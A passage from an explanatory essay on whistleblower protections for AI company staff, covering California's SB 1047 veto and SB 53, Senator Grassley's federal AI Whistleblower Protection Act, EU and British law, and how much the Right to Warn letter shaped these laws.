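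Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Much of the technology industry and several members of Congress from California had lobbied against it. The employees' letter had more than seven times as many signatories as the Right to Warn letter, but they couldn't put pressure on the governor by threatening to resign, as they could with an employer.

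### From the veto to SB 53

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly criticised the bill. Their group published its final report in June 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues cited the Right to Warn letter when discussing whistleblowers and took up its main complaint about the law. They observed that a company could break its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of a broader range of conduct. They did not address how such protection should interact with non-disclosure agreements. The early reviewers they thanked included Toner; Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI readiness team; and Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who had represented the letter's signatories. Insiders and their allies therefore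 had a chance to comment, although outsiders cannot tell which suggestions were theirs.

In early 2025, before the report appeared, Wiener put the whistleblower provisions into a new bill, SB 53, along with a plan for a public computing cluster. He added duties to publish safety information that summer, once the report was out. Starting with whistleblower protections made sense because companies had less reason to fight them than rules on testing and liability.

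Companies still got a narrower law than SB 53's early drafts proposed. Those drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these groups. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, though the timing alone doesn't show that the amendments were the reason. Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

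### Whom SB 53 protects

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection in the law. Any employee whose contract falls under California law is protected when reporting that a company has violated SB 53, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

California's Labor Code section 1107 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone is harmed. The limits of the definition are unclear, but it surely includes someone who tests models for their ability to help make weapons and probably excludes someone who prepares training data.

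Suppose both of these people learn that a new model gives useful help with making a virus, and that managers intend to release it anyway. The tester can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and the company may not punish her for it. Her colleague is protected only if she can point to a violation. SB 53 creates some violations she could report, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company has publicly misdescribed the test results, she can report that.

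This part of the law also covers only very large dangers. It does not cover a tester who expects a model to help criminals steal $900 million, because the threshold is $1 billion in damage. The statute excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, an exclusion that would matter to researchers like those who left Google over its military work.

California's *SB 53* also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the act. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also send quarterly summaries of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands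 Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These summaries make it hard for a chief executive to keep repeated complaints from the board.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden of proof would have helped employees in disputes where nobody outside the company could establish its motive. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. These are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

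Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes SB 53 as protecting staff who "warn the public", but the act covers only reports to officials and people inside the company. It would not have protected Jacob Coxon for his posts about Anthropic, or the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for messages to an outside safety researcher, even though the researchers' jobs probably made them covered employees. The law may have more effect through the figures it generates. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state, which would be the first public count of any kind.

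### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, which describes Saunders's complaint about GPT-4 almost exactly. The second is a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

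The wording on danger covers conduct that breaks no law. Congress already used the same standard for federal civil servants, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required those employees to show an impending catastrophe. They argue that a researcher who believes a model is gravely dangerous shouldn't have to find a law it breaks before warning the government. They write that New York is the only state that generally protects private-sector staff in that position. They also point out that Congress usually legislates after a disaster, as it did after the energy company Enron collapsed and after the 2008 financial crisis. With AI, Congress already has evidence of how companies keep staff quiet.

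With a standard this broad, an employee who has lost an internal argument can always say that the company responded inadequately, and managers may hesitate to dismiss a poor worker who has filed such a report. The bill limits these problems by requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger, so a vague fear that AI is moving too fast would not qualify.

The bill is wider than SB 53 in most respects:

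- It covers all current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors, but the original text already included them.
- They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a responsible person at the company.
- They complain first to the Secretary of Labor and can take the company to a federal court, with a jury, if there is no decision within 180 days.
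- An employee who wins gets her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.
- No contract can waive these rights, and a company can't force her into private arbitration first.

Under the bill, a researcher on a $500,000 salary who was wrongly dismissed and out of work for two years would receive $2 million before interest. Many AI staff would lose shares worth more than that, and the bill doesn't mention equity. But it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which would probably stop a company from clawing back a whistleblower's vested equity or excluding her from a share sale. OpenAI's former staff had no protection this direct in the summer of 2024. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting. It also doesn't protect staff who go to a newspaper or an outside organisation such as METR.

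The Senate gave the bill to its health and labour committee, which Grassley doesn't chair. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried and failed to pass the original by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but which any senator can block. The Legal 500 described the act as still pending on 5 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the Senate and House pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

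Congress could also weaken what California has enacted. In June 2026 Trahan and Republican representative Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft of AI legislation that would override many state laws on how companies build models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft includes whistleblower protections. Staff would gain if Congress combined it with Grassley's wording, but could lose if Congress replaced SB 53 with weaker protections.

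### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the act. Workers can't sign away their rights under the directive, whether in an employment contract or an arbitration clause. Someone who makes a permitted report or public disclosure doesn't breach a confidentiality clause if she reasonably believes it was necessary to reveal a violation.

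The EU's whistleblower directive covers only violations of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher in Paris who believes her employer skipped this work can therefore report a violation before any harm occurs. Most frontier AI staff work in California, however, which limits the directive's effect.

Britain's Employment Rights Act, which limits contract terms such as Google DeepMind's lifetime clause, protects employees who report a danger to even one person's health or safety. An employee can go to the press if she reasonably believes her information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. She must normally have first raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. If she is dismissed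 for speaking out, a tribunal can award her unlimited compensation. But the tribunal rules only afterward, so a researcher can't be sure beforehand that it will find her conduct reasonable.

### The letter's demands and the law in force

| Demand in the Right to Warn letter | California | European Union | Britain | Federal bill, not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risk, and no loss of vested equity for it | Partly: contracts can't block reports to officials or managers | Partly: contracts can't block permitted reports or publication | Partly: contracts can't block protected disclosures | Partly: would also bar retaliation against former staff |
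| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly: an internal channel, with summaries for directors | Partly: internal and official channels; member states decide on anonymity | No general duty | No |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No | Only on the terms below | Only on the terms below | No |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No | Yes, for breaches of EU law | Yes, on strict conditions | No |

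For staff in California, the law now partly meets two of the demands and doesn't address the others. A non-disparagement clause can still stop a former employee from publishing an article that criticises her old company's safety testing, as long as it leaves her free to talk to officials. US legislators have treated whistleblowing as a way to inform the government, but the signatories also wanted to inform the public, partly because they doubted that the government would act.

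European and British law comes closer to meeting the demand that companies resisted most, protection for going public with confidential evidence. But AI company staff did not bring these rules about, since both sets are older than the letter.

### How much staff had to do with it

The evidence for staff influence is strongest for the federal bill. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's office said that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements had discouraged disclosures to the government, and recalled his 2024 letter to Altman. Schatz, another sponsor, had written to OpenAI that summer, and Josh Hawley, a third, was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders. Twenty-two organisations backing the bill cited a June 2024 public statement by employees who feared retaliation. The National Whistleblower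 Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the statement's signatories "the heart and soul of accountability".

Advocates tend to credit individuals, so their praise alone is weak evidence of the insiders' influence. The sponsors were also already receptive. Warren and Trahan had previously introduced bills to protect whistleblowers on COVID-19 spending, consumer protection and securities, and some member of Congress would probably have proposed the same protection for AI whistleblowers eventually. The insiders are most likely the reason the bill came in 2025 and covers stolen models and dangers that break no law, but they have not been able to get it passed.

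The evidence that the letter influenced the law is weaker in California. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower provisions in the spring of 2024, before the exit contracts or the letter became public, so legislators didn't get the idea from either. The letter may have helped the idea survive the veto, since Wiener reintroduced those provisions first and the governor's own experts then cited the letter in support of them. The duty to publish safety frameworks owes more to general concern about AI, the experts' report and companies' earlier voluntary promises.

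The bills of 2026 on the behaviour of AI itself have other origins. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) presents them against the background of Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and the break-in at Hugging Face. The dates mostly rule out Coxon, who resigned on about 8 September:

- Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, on 23 July. It came from their June draft, so the break-in can't have inspired it either.
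- The AI Kill Switch Act appeared on the same day, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September.
- The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act announced it on 9 September, and the event they cited was the break-in.

Coxon may still have increased the pressure to pass the four bills. But Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" within a week of Coxon's resignation, and the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. None of the bills had become law by early December.
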